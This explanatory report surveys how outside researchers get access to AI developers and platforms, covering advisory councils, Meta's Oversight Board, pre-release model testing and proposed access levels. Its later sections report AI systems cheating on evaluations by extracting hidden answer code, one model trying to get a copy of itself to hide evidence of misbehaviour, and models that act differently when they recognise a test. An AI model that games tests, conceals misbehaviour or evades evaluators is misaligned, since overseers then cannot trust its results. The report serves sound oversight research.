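# How outside researchers get access to large technology companies on AI safety questions, and the limits of that access

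## What outside researchers need to see, and the ways they get to see it

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and a partly overlapping group runs the online platforms that billions of people use. These companies hold most of the evidence about the risks of their systems, including the models, training records, logs of user activity, and the rules that rank posts in a feed. Some outside researchers have no more access than an ordinary customer, while others work in a company's offices under a contract that limits what they may say afterwards.

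Outside researchers include academics, journalists, civil society groups and commercial auditors. In AI they also include a few small specialist organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test models for dangerous abilities and for signs that a model pursues aims its developer never intended. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. People move between the evaluators and the companies, and the field has always been small. Payment can also tie evaluators to the companies. METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI developers, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), no payment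 depends on the results.

### Why a company's own tests do not settle the matter

Companies test their own models, often at length, and their staff know the systems better than any outsider can. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers founded, accordingly describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement for it. But it is hard for readers to judge how much they can infer from a company's report on itself.

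A company racing to release a model also decides whether the model is too risky to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. (Several of its authors work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, so they have an interest in the conclusion.) Even without such pressure, a team can miss things because people who work closely together come to share assumptions. OpenAI acknowledges this, giving protection against "blind spots" and "self-confirmation" as reasons for inviting outsiders in. The paper offers some evidence that outside testing works, citing tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. These tests show that outsiders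 catch some of what insiders miss, but not how much both miss.

In most sciences, a second laboratory can repeat an experiment to check the result. Outside researchers usually can't do this with a company's safety test, because only the company can run the model and only its staff know the full test conditions. Readers of the published summary also can't tell whether someone softened or left out bad results. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* partly addresses this by listing what an assessment should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities and the checks on the results.

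Even with full disclosure, outsiders would lack the means to run some tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a set of models whose weights anyone can download, it trained versions of them for dangerous tasks to estimate the worst a malicious user could do. Few organisations outside the large labs have the hardware and skill for that, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. Their comments changed the final procedure, but the results still came from OpenAI's own tests.

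### What may need examining

In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), the US government agency NTIA said that evaluators need documentation, data, code and models, and sometimes information about how a company makes and controls its decisions. Commenters had told the agency that lack of access to these was one of the main barriers to holding AI developers accountable. With the platforms included, the list comes to seven items, each given here with one safety question that depends on it.

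- The model's behaviour, meaning what it does with a given input. Would it help a novice make a biological weapon? For GPT-5, OpenAI had specialists try scenarios of their own on a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse harmful requests, and score how much it would help a beginner.
- The model's internals: its weights, which are the numbers that training sets, and its activations, the values it computes while handling an input. Does the model recognise when someone is testing it?
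- Training data. Did the model learn from illegal material, such as images of child abuse? Researchers have found such content in widely used public datasets. The leading companies' own collections are mostly closed to that kind of search. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found no leading developer that appeared to have disclosed training data beyond the lowest of its levels of access, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data.
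- The company's internal use of AI. Can AI agents that work for the company's own engineers get around its controls? The question became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) traces the company's promise of deeper outside access to that episode.
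- Safety procedures. Did the company follow its own rules before it released a model? The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that companies' published safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits.
- User data, such as chat logs and records of what people clicked. Do long conversations with a chatbot make people in distress more likely to harm themselves? Test prompts cannot answer this, because the harm shows in real people over time.
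- The ranking of content. Does a video platform steer teenagers towards material about eating disorders? A teenager's feed shows the result, while the ranking algorithm that produced it is usually a commercial secret.

### Four kinds of access

The standard vocabulary for the kinds of access comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. To see how these differ, suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model deceives its users. She gives it programming tasks it cannot complete and checks whether it admits failure or reports success.

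With black-box access, a researcher can only send inputs and see outputs. If the model says its code works and the code fails when she runs it, she has caught a false statement, but not necessarily a deception, since the model could have been mistaken.

A clean record is even harder to interpret. If a model lies in one task out of 10,000, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no lies (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905), while a service that handles ten million tasks a day would produce a thousand. As a rule of thumb, an evaluator who sees no lies in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is 0.3%.

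Even that figure assumes the model behaves the same way with her as with a customer. Apollo Research (2026) warns of "evaluation awareness", the ability to tell a test from real use. A model that could deceive and recognise a test might look harmless to her and behave differently after release. Running more trials would not help, because the model could recognise those as tests too.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, commonly sampling probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. These help evaluators detect rare lies, because they can show that an honest answer was only slightly more likely than a false one before the false one ever appears. The raw chain of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers, also fits best here, although the 2024 paper does not classify it. If the model writes there that the code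 fails and that the user probably won't check, honest error is no longer a plausible explanation. OpenAI gave several outside organisations this kind of access for GPT-5, partly so that they could look for sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. A clean chain of thought is weaker evidence than an incriminating one because, as Casper and colleagues point out, language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the process that produced the answer.

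White-box access lets an evaluator inspect a model's weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in one place would alter the output) and train the model further. She can then look for deception inside the model, even if the model never puts it into words. Casper and colleagues give the related example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal state whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal, the auditor has much better evidence against pandering than any number of transcripts could provide. The evaluator could use the same method to check whether the model recognises tests. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether the model takes a conversation for a test, her clean results are more likely to hold after release. These methods are imperfect, and a classifier may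 find nothing only because it is weak.

The company can allow all of this without handing over the weights, by running the evaluator's code on its own servers and returning the results. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access.

Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, logs, documents and staff. With it, the evaluator could learn whether training had rewarded the model for reporting success whether or not the code worked, and whether the company's own testers had already noticed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes such work. In November 2026, Transluce agreed to spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, among other behaviours.

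Each of the four kinds of access can leave out something that another provides, and outside-the-box access doesn't include the rest. A researcher with all of a model's weights cannot recover the training records or the minutes of a launch meeting from them, and a company can share those minutes without giving any access to the model. What researchers can learn also depends on which version of the model they get. By default, OpenAI gives assessors access to models that it means to release, and it provides helpful-only models or non-public information when it considers that the evaluation needs them. To find out when the deception began, the evaluator would want earlier checkpoints, the copies of the model that engineers save during training.

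### Permission, law, or neither

Outside researchers' access rests on one of three bases. The most common basis for access to anything non-public is the company's permission. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, that can give the developer considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. A company that grants access voluntarily can also decline to renew it. Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' recent efforts were good but rested only on "their goodwill", which he did not think was enough.

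The law can compel access instead. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to some of the data of very large platforms. The rules for AI developers are newer and less extensive. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. A duty to publish or to report to a regulator does not by itself give researchers access, and a legal minimum can become the norm. The Code of Practice sets a minimum of 20 business days for an outside evaluation. As of January 2026, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, no leading developer appeared to have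 given evaluators longer.

Finally, researchers can work without the company's permission by collecting public pages automatically, setting up test accounts, or asking volunteers to donate their own data. The line between permitted and unpermitted research is blurry, because anyone who studies a public chatbot has accepted the company's terms of service but may not be following them. Some researchers therefore ask for a safe harbour, a promise or rule that protects good-faith work from lawsuits and account bans.

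### The companies' reasons for limits

Companies give four reasons for withholding evidence, the first of which is security. Each person with deep access adds another way for weights to leak or an intruder to get in, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Some information is also dangerous in itself. Developers already withhold details of how they expect attackers to use AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because those details might help the attackers.

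User privacy is the second. Chat logs contain medical questions, family quarrels and confidential work, and the people who typed them did not agree to be studied. Privacy law also restricts which datasets a company may share, whatever the researcher's intentions.

Trade secrets come up in almost every negotiation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. An evaluator who works with several rival developers might also carry ideas from one to another. Apollo Research suggests that a third party could review the sensitive material and report only its conclusion. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, observe that evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions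 in advance can train a model to pass them.

Finally, access can create legal exposure. Export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Training data may contain copyrighted work, and a company that lets outsiders inspect it could provide evidence to people suing the company. Sharing internal documents that record a known risk could do the same.

The table gives the usual terms of each channel. Individual agreements vary.

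| Channel | Who decides on access | What the researcher sees | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory councils | The company, which picks the members | What the company chooses to present | Mostly the company; members within their confidentiality terms |
| Model interfaces | The company, through its terms of service or a special agreement | Inputs and outputs, sometimes the raw chain of thought or a helpful-only model | The researcher for public models; for unreleased ones, often only with the company's approval |
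| Evaluators inside companies | The company, by contract | Some internal models, training processes, documents and approved staff | The evaluator, after the company redacts confidential information |
| Sandboxed research environments | The company or a body acting for it | Company data that stays inside the environment | The researcher, usually after a check on what leaves |
| Government institutes | The government and the company by agreement, or the law | Often models before release | The institute and the company, within their agreement |
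| Legal rights to platform data | A national regulator, under the Digital Services Act | The data that the approved request covers | The researcher |
| Research without permission | The researcher | Public pages, test accounts, donated data | The researcher, at their own legal risk |

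## Advisory councils and dialogues with companies

An advisory council is a group of outside experts that one or more companies consult about their products and policies. Members hear the company's plans and comment on them, but seldom receive data or test anything themselves. What a council can achieve depends largely on who picks its members, what the company tells them, whether the company has to respond to their advice, whether anyone publishes that advice, and who can dissolve the council.

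### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI set up its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025 to advise on how its products affect users' emotions and mental health. The company chose the members, most of whom study technology and mental health. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), they meet the teams they advise, attend regular check-ins and discuss questions such as how a chatbot should behave in sensitive situations. OpenAI still makes the final decisions, stating, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It promises in general terms to share what comes out of the work, but does not commit to responding to the council or publishing its advice.

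A council on these terms can still change a product. OpenAI consulted several future members informally while building parental controls. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and their comments changed the tone of those messages. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI also credits the council with helping on a feature that lets an adult name a trusted person to notify if the adult may need support. Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither mentions any advice it turned down.

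The council's best-known advice was against allowing erotica in ChatGPT. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says the members unanimously opposed the plan when OpenAI briefed them on it in January 2026. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

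Data supported the worry about minors. OpenAI's age-prediction system had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that would be 12 million children. OpenAI told the council that it planned to go ahead anyway.

In March OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The council may have contributed to the decision, but its unanimous opposition had not been enough in January. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several other reasons. Some staff doubted that the feature served the company's mission. Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that engineers found hard to filter out. Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for so little revenue, which may have been the decisive objection, according to The Next Web.

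### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which took its first cases in 2020, has much stronger formal powers. It reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and its rulings on those posts bind the company. The board also makes recommendations about Meta's rules and systems and writes policy advisory opinions, which are longer reports on general questions that Meta puts to it, but Meta is free to reject both.

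According to the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), Meta and the first co-chairs recruited the original members together. The Board now votes on new candidates, and the trustees of its funding trust, who are selected by Meta, make the formal appointments. The trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a ruling on content.

For each case, Meta must supply the post, where it appeared, basic information about the people involved, the history of its moderation and the reasons for the decision. The Board can ask for more, such as how many people saw the post. Meta may refuse if it decides that the Board doesn't reasonably need the information, that providing it isn't technically feasible, or that legal, privacy or safety concerns prevent it. Members may use what they receive only to consider the case, not for their own research.

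Meta has seven days to carry out a Board ruling on a post, unless doing so could break the law, and 60 days to reply publicly to a recommendation. The Board publishes its decisions. Meta may check some of them for personal information before publication, but it may not change their substance.

Meta also funds the Board through a trust and cannot take the money back if it dislikes a decision. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, and Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports a further, undisclosed sum. The bylaws do not require Meta to keep paying after these commitments end, but they prevent it from removing the Board's existing powers without the consent of two-thirds of the members.

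### What the Board has changed, and what it has not

The Oversight Board says in its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, that Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. This figure is hard to interpret because it counts a clearer notification the same as a change to the moderation system, and because a board could raise the percentage by recommending things the company already wanted to do.

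Individual changes are more informative. Meta told the Board that it removed more posts over the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", than over any other word. Its rules treated the word as praise whenever it appeared near the name of a person or group that Meta had listed as dangerous, although people also use it in news reports and in mourning. The Board advised Meta to stop removing such posts automatically, and Meta adopted most of the advice. Afterwards the Board's data team found a 19.5% increase in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. The rule change would be expected to increase such posts, though events in the news could also have made the word more common.

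Another example is cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them, during which harmful posts could stay up for weeks. After the Board made 32 recommendations, Meta reported that it was resolving 90% of new cases in the queue in 96% less time than six months earlier. But the Board investigated the programme only after a whistleblower revealed it, which shows that the right to ask questions is less useful to people who don't know what to ask about.

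Meta has also refused to release data that the Board requested. After Meta wrongly removed posts about abortion, the Board asked it to regularly publish the data it uses to check how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement. Those data could show whether the errors were isolated or systematic. The Board concedes in its report that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

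Meta also does not have to consult the Board before it acts. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to posts. It also loosened its rules on hateful speech. Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks* reports that Meta did not consult the Board on any of these changes. The Board responded through its own cases, attaching 17 recommendations about the overhaul to its rulings that April, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

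Later that year Meta did ask the Oversight Board for an opinion, on what to consider when deciding which countries to leave out as it expanded Community Notes abroad. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Board warned of risks in repressive states, during some elections, and in crises and conflicts. By September 2026 Meta was testing the system in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for fact-checkers there too. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), the Board called this insufficient and urged Meta to keep both. Meta had asked about where to expand, not whether to drop the fact-checkers, so the Board had to raise that larger question on its own initiative. In October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued another public statement, about Meta's handling of election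 content, including in Brazil.

### Bodies that companies closed, and bodies they cannot close

A company that voluntarily sets up an advisory council can also dissolve it. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and cancelled it little more than a week later, after employees protested against the appointment of the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, which brought together dozens of civil society groups, lasted from 2016 until December 2022. Twitter dissolved it by email shortly before a scheduled meeting, weeks after Elon Musk bought the company.

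The Christchurch Call Advisory Network, made up mainly of civil society groups, advises the governments and companies that have signed the Christchurch Call, including on how to protect free expression. The Call is a set of voluntary commitments against terrorist content online. New Zealand and France launched it in 2019, after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. A charity, the Christchurch Call Foundation, has coordinated the Call since 2024. No single company owns the network or can dissolve it, but companies do not have to follow its advice.

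A newer advisory body outside the companies has an unusual design, though it deals with mathematics rather than safety. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) describes nine mathematicians who advise OpenAI, and any other AI company that asks, on how to release mathematical results responsibly. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, hosts the group. The group's members are unpaid and plan to publish their recommendations. OpenAI can't shut the group down, though it can stop consulting it.

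| Body | What members see | Must the company answer? | Who publishes the advice | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's well-being council | What OpenAI presents | No | OpenAI, if it chooses | OpenAI |
| Oversight Board | A standard case file, and more if Meta agrees | Yes, publicly; rulings on posts are binding | The Board | Meta, by not renewing the funding |
| Christchurch Call Advisory Network | What governments and companies share | No | The network | Its members or the Call's organisers |
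| Mathematics advisory group | What the companies share | No | The group | The group or its host |

### The charge of legitimacy without scrutiny

Critics object that councils can make a company look supervised when nobody is supervising it. The company announces a list of respected names, and the public reasonably assumes that these people have examined the product, when they may only have heard a presentation about it. If they have also agreed to confidentiality, they can't easily correct the impression. If OpenAI had launched its adult mode on schedule and the Wall Street Journal had not reported the January meeting, users would have known that the company had a well-being council but not that the council had objected.

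Stronger bodies can be criticized on the same grounds. In Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) writes that regulators and other platforms increasingly look to the Board as a model. Meta had not consulted the Board before making its largest change to content moderation about a year earlier.

Defenders of advisory councils can point out that advice is easiest to follow before a company has built anything. Companies tell advisers about unfinished products partly because they expect the advisers to keep quiet, and advisers may be blunter in private. The phrase "sexy suicide coach", for example, would be unlikely to appear in a jointly drafted press release. A few meetings also cost far less than a technical assessment, so a company can consult advisers on many more decisions. An article in Just Security makes a more ambitious claim, that the Oversight Board's private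 system of adjudication can be a meaningful check on a platform's power.

This defence is strongest for the parental controls, where the advisers and the company wanted roughly the same thing. It is weaker when advice threatens revenue or a public promise, since a company can then hear the advice without acting on it. Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company acted. But a company can protect frank discussion without hiding the result. The Oversight Board, for example, deliberates in private but publishes its conclusions, including dissenting views, and Meta replies publicly.

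An outside body's right to publish works best when the company also has a duty to respond. Otherwise the company can ignore even a public report, and if the body has no right to publish, the company's answer can stay in a private email. In July 2026 the Oversight Board turned to AI models, which Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, describes as an attempt to extend its influence beyond Meta. The Board's bylaws bind only Meta, so other developers need not reply. Informal dialogue has the same weakness. The Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* says that a growing number of the outside partners who alert Meta to crises complain that the company does not respond.

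A secure budget protects a body from sudden closure and pays for people to check what the company did. The Board's data team, for instance, tracks Meta's changes with its own methods and asks for proof. But even the best-funded council lacks evidence, and a budget can't make up for that. Psychologists can warn that a chatbot may foster dependence, but they cannot say how many users it affects without data on those users. A council can press a company to open other channels for research access, and Meta reports that it has continued to widen researchers' access to its Content Library, a research database. Advisers can also produce some evidence themselves if the company lets them use the product systematically. OpenAI has a second group, drawn from its Global Physician Network, whose clinicians and researchers test how ChatGPT responds and advise on how it should respond.

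## Testing AI models through an interface

Advisers who want their own evidence have to test the model, and nearly all outside testing of AI models runs through an interface. The evaluator's computer sends text to the model and receives its answers over an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The model's weights stay on the company's servers. A student paying for public access and a specialist testing an unreleased model both work this way. What they can learn depends on which version of the model the company makes available and for how long.

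### Customers, subsidised researchers and invited testers

Anyone can pay to use a released model and study it. A researcher who does this chooses her own questions and, under the terms OpenAI described to the Future of Life Institute, can publish without the company's approval. But she has to work with the model's filters on and within a customer's usage limits, and she can't start before the public release. If the company later withdraws that version, nobody can repeat her experiment.

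Testing at scale is also expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give researchers free API credits, and OpenAI also offers credits as one way to pay the assessors it invites. The credits let researchers run more tests, but don't by themselves give them access to anything a paying customer can't see.

Some programmes change what the model will answer. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, vetted security researchers and life-science organisations can apply for help that the public version would refuse. OpenAI keeps monitoring them and still blocks the most dangerous requests. These programmes mainly serve people who want to use the model in their work rather than test it.

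In pre-release testing, the company invites an evaluator to examine a model that no customer has yet.

### From invitation to system card

The company first picks the evaluator. OpenAI often chooses organisations it has worked with before, because they already know its policies and safeguards and can start quickly. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it chooses outside groups for their expertise. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI, the developer of Grok, names its outside testers, so readers can't judge their competence or independence.

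After the evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement, the company supplies one or more checkpoints. These may differ from the released model, because training often continues during the test. The company also decides which safeguards to leave on. Filters outside the model scan questions and answers and block some of them. The model itself is also trained to refuse certain requests, and it still does so when the filters are off. A helpful-only model, which OpenAI now calls "railfree", has neither the filters nor the trained refusals.

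Two tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, show how much this choice matters. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched off the filters but left the refusals in place. The model refused so many protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also received a railfree version. One task measured whether the model could design genetic sequences that get past the screening DNA suppliers use. The version intended for release refused outright. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the railfree version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested, although the method it found would be inconvenient in practice. Testing only the release version would not have shown what the model could do if a user got around the refusal.

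The evaluator then connects to the model, sometimes with a higher usage limit than customers have. Evaluators may ask the company not to store their questions, so that it cannot train future models on them. They also need a harness to test a model as an agent. This software lets the model use tools and work through a task in many steps. A poor harness can make a model look weaker than it is, so OpenAI gave outside assessors a guide to setting up its own harness.

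After testing, the evaluator reports to the company, which may try to reproduce the findings or fix the problems and ask for another round. Before it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI had four private organisations look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They started on 3 June 2026 and worked for more than a month. Unlike a real attacker, they could see how the filters classified each message and read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. OpenAI reports that, before launch, it dealt with everything these four found. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had similar access, found new jailbreaks in every round and expected further testing to find more.

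Finally, the company summarises the results in the system card. For GPT-5, evaluators could check OpenAI's summaries for factual accuracy, but OpenAI had the final say on what the card contained.

### How long evaluators get

Companies don't always disclose how long a test lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is the most convenient collection of the published figures. Its author, miclchen, compiled it with an AI model and spot-checked the results. Other sources support two of its entries. SecureBio's own report gives the same dates for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its longest outside test of GPT-5 took between two and three weeks.

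| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time with the model before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, with first access on 10 July, four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week, from 22 September |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
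| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, from 2 to 9 April |

Evaluators with one to three weeks can run the tests they already have, but they seldom have time to design new ones for an unfamiliar model or to repeat a test that went wrong. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

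Some developers report giving evaluators more time. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that an evaluator had between three and five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. The xAI figure would exceed the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice, which no leading developer had appeared to do, but the evaluator is unnamed, so nobody can check it. Longer tests can also delay a release, and the model may change so much during testing that the early results no longer apply.

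### Three levels of access

The terms of access vary in more than length. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine access to the model, information about it, and time. Each level includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
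| Model access | Inputs and outputs, including from checkpoints and helpful-only versions; raw chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's data); word probabilities; control over how the model picks words; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective; direct access to the filters |
| Information | The model's standing instructions and tools; topics included in or excluded from training data; how the safeguards work and perform; the company's statements about its own tests | Settings for tools and sampling; detailed methods of the company's tests | Composition of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on employees' access |
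| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or when the release depends on the result |

The paper matches these levels to three phrases in the Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This matching is an interpretation, since the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper counts AL2 as the state of the art because companies have already provided several of its elements. It considers AL2 feasible today because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably handle any that remain. According to the paper, no outside evaluator was known to have tried white-box access on a closed model at the time of writing.

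AL1 requires more than its "black-box" label suggests. Of the tests in the earlier table, perhaps only GPT-5's lasted long enough to meet it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but puts the raw chain of thought in AL2 rather than AL1. A company that shares the raw chain of thought could therefore describe the same access as AL1 or as partly AL2, so a list of what the evaluator received is more useful than the label.

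A company can sometimes make up for limiting one kind of access by providing more of another. If it can give an evaluator only a week, sharing the model's word probabilities lets the evaluator reach a precise estimate with fewer tests, whereas the evaluator wouldn't have time to read most of a thousand pages of documents. But some kinds of access have no substitute. Without access to the model's internals, an evaluator would struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave), even with the whole training dataset.

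### What METR could not measure in GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an experienced evaluator, had more than ordinary access to GPT-5.6 Sol for its June 2026 evaluation. According to METR, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, the harness guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published text.

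METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated, and its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts. Counting them as failures, its usual method, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

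More time with the same tasks would probably not have solved this. METR needed tasks that were longer and harder to cheat on, and a company can't supply those by giving more access to its model. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research, but it based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its internal use of the model, including some in which the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. If a later model showed fewer of them, it might be better behaved or only better at hiding misbehaviour, and METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to internal systems to tell which.

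OpenAI's summary in the system card accurately reports that METR had no robust measurement, but it omits all three estimates and METR's warning about later models. It adds OpenAI's own explanation of the cheating, that training the model to be persistent may have led it to continue past the limits of the task.

### What a clean test record leaves open

Even when a model doesn't cheat, black-box testing reveals little about rare failures. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, an evaluator who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can't rule out a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

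She would need about three million clean tests to bring the limit down to one in a million. Running them in one week would take about five tests every second. If each test were a ten-minute agent task, she would have to run about 3,000 at once.

Researchers who can see a model's word probabilities can detect a rare answer without running the same prompt many times, but mainly when the dangerous answer is short. The probabilities help much less with long agent tasks, which can go wrong in many ways.

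The 0.3% limit also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Evaluators write their own prompts, so they will miss a failure that appears only in a language they didn't try, however many tests they run in other languages. Casper, Ezell and colleagues made this problem central to their 2024 case against relying on black-box audits, arguing that evaluators can cover only a tiny part of what users might type and that the results depend heavily on how clever the evaluators' prompts are. An evaluator with access to gradients can search systematically for inputs that cause harm, and one who can fine-tune the model can check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model not to display it.

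Most of the evidence for these methods comes from models with public weights, since outsiders have rarely been able to try them on closed ones. On public models, attacks on the internals have brought out harmful behaviour that prompting did not. A developer could fairly object that such attacks exaggerate the risk from a closed model because customers can't alter its internals, but this holds only while the weights stay secret and the company doesn't let customers fine-tune the model. An evaluator who wants to know what would happen if the weights were stolen needs the higher estimate of risk that these attacks give.

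### Models that recognise tests

A newer argument for deeper access is that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model partway through a task. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This kind of editing, which an ordinary interface doesn't allow, gives better evidence that awareness of testing affects behaviour than a correlation would.

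Reading a model's chain of thought reveals only the suspicions of being tested that it writes down. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs in 6.5% of cases that the model recognized a test without writing so, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. A falling rate of written suspicion is therefore hard to interpret. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or it may just write about it less.

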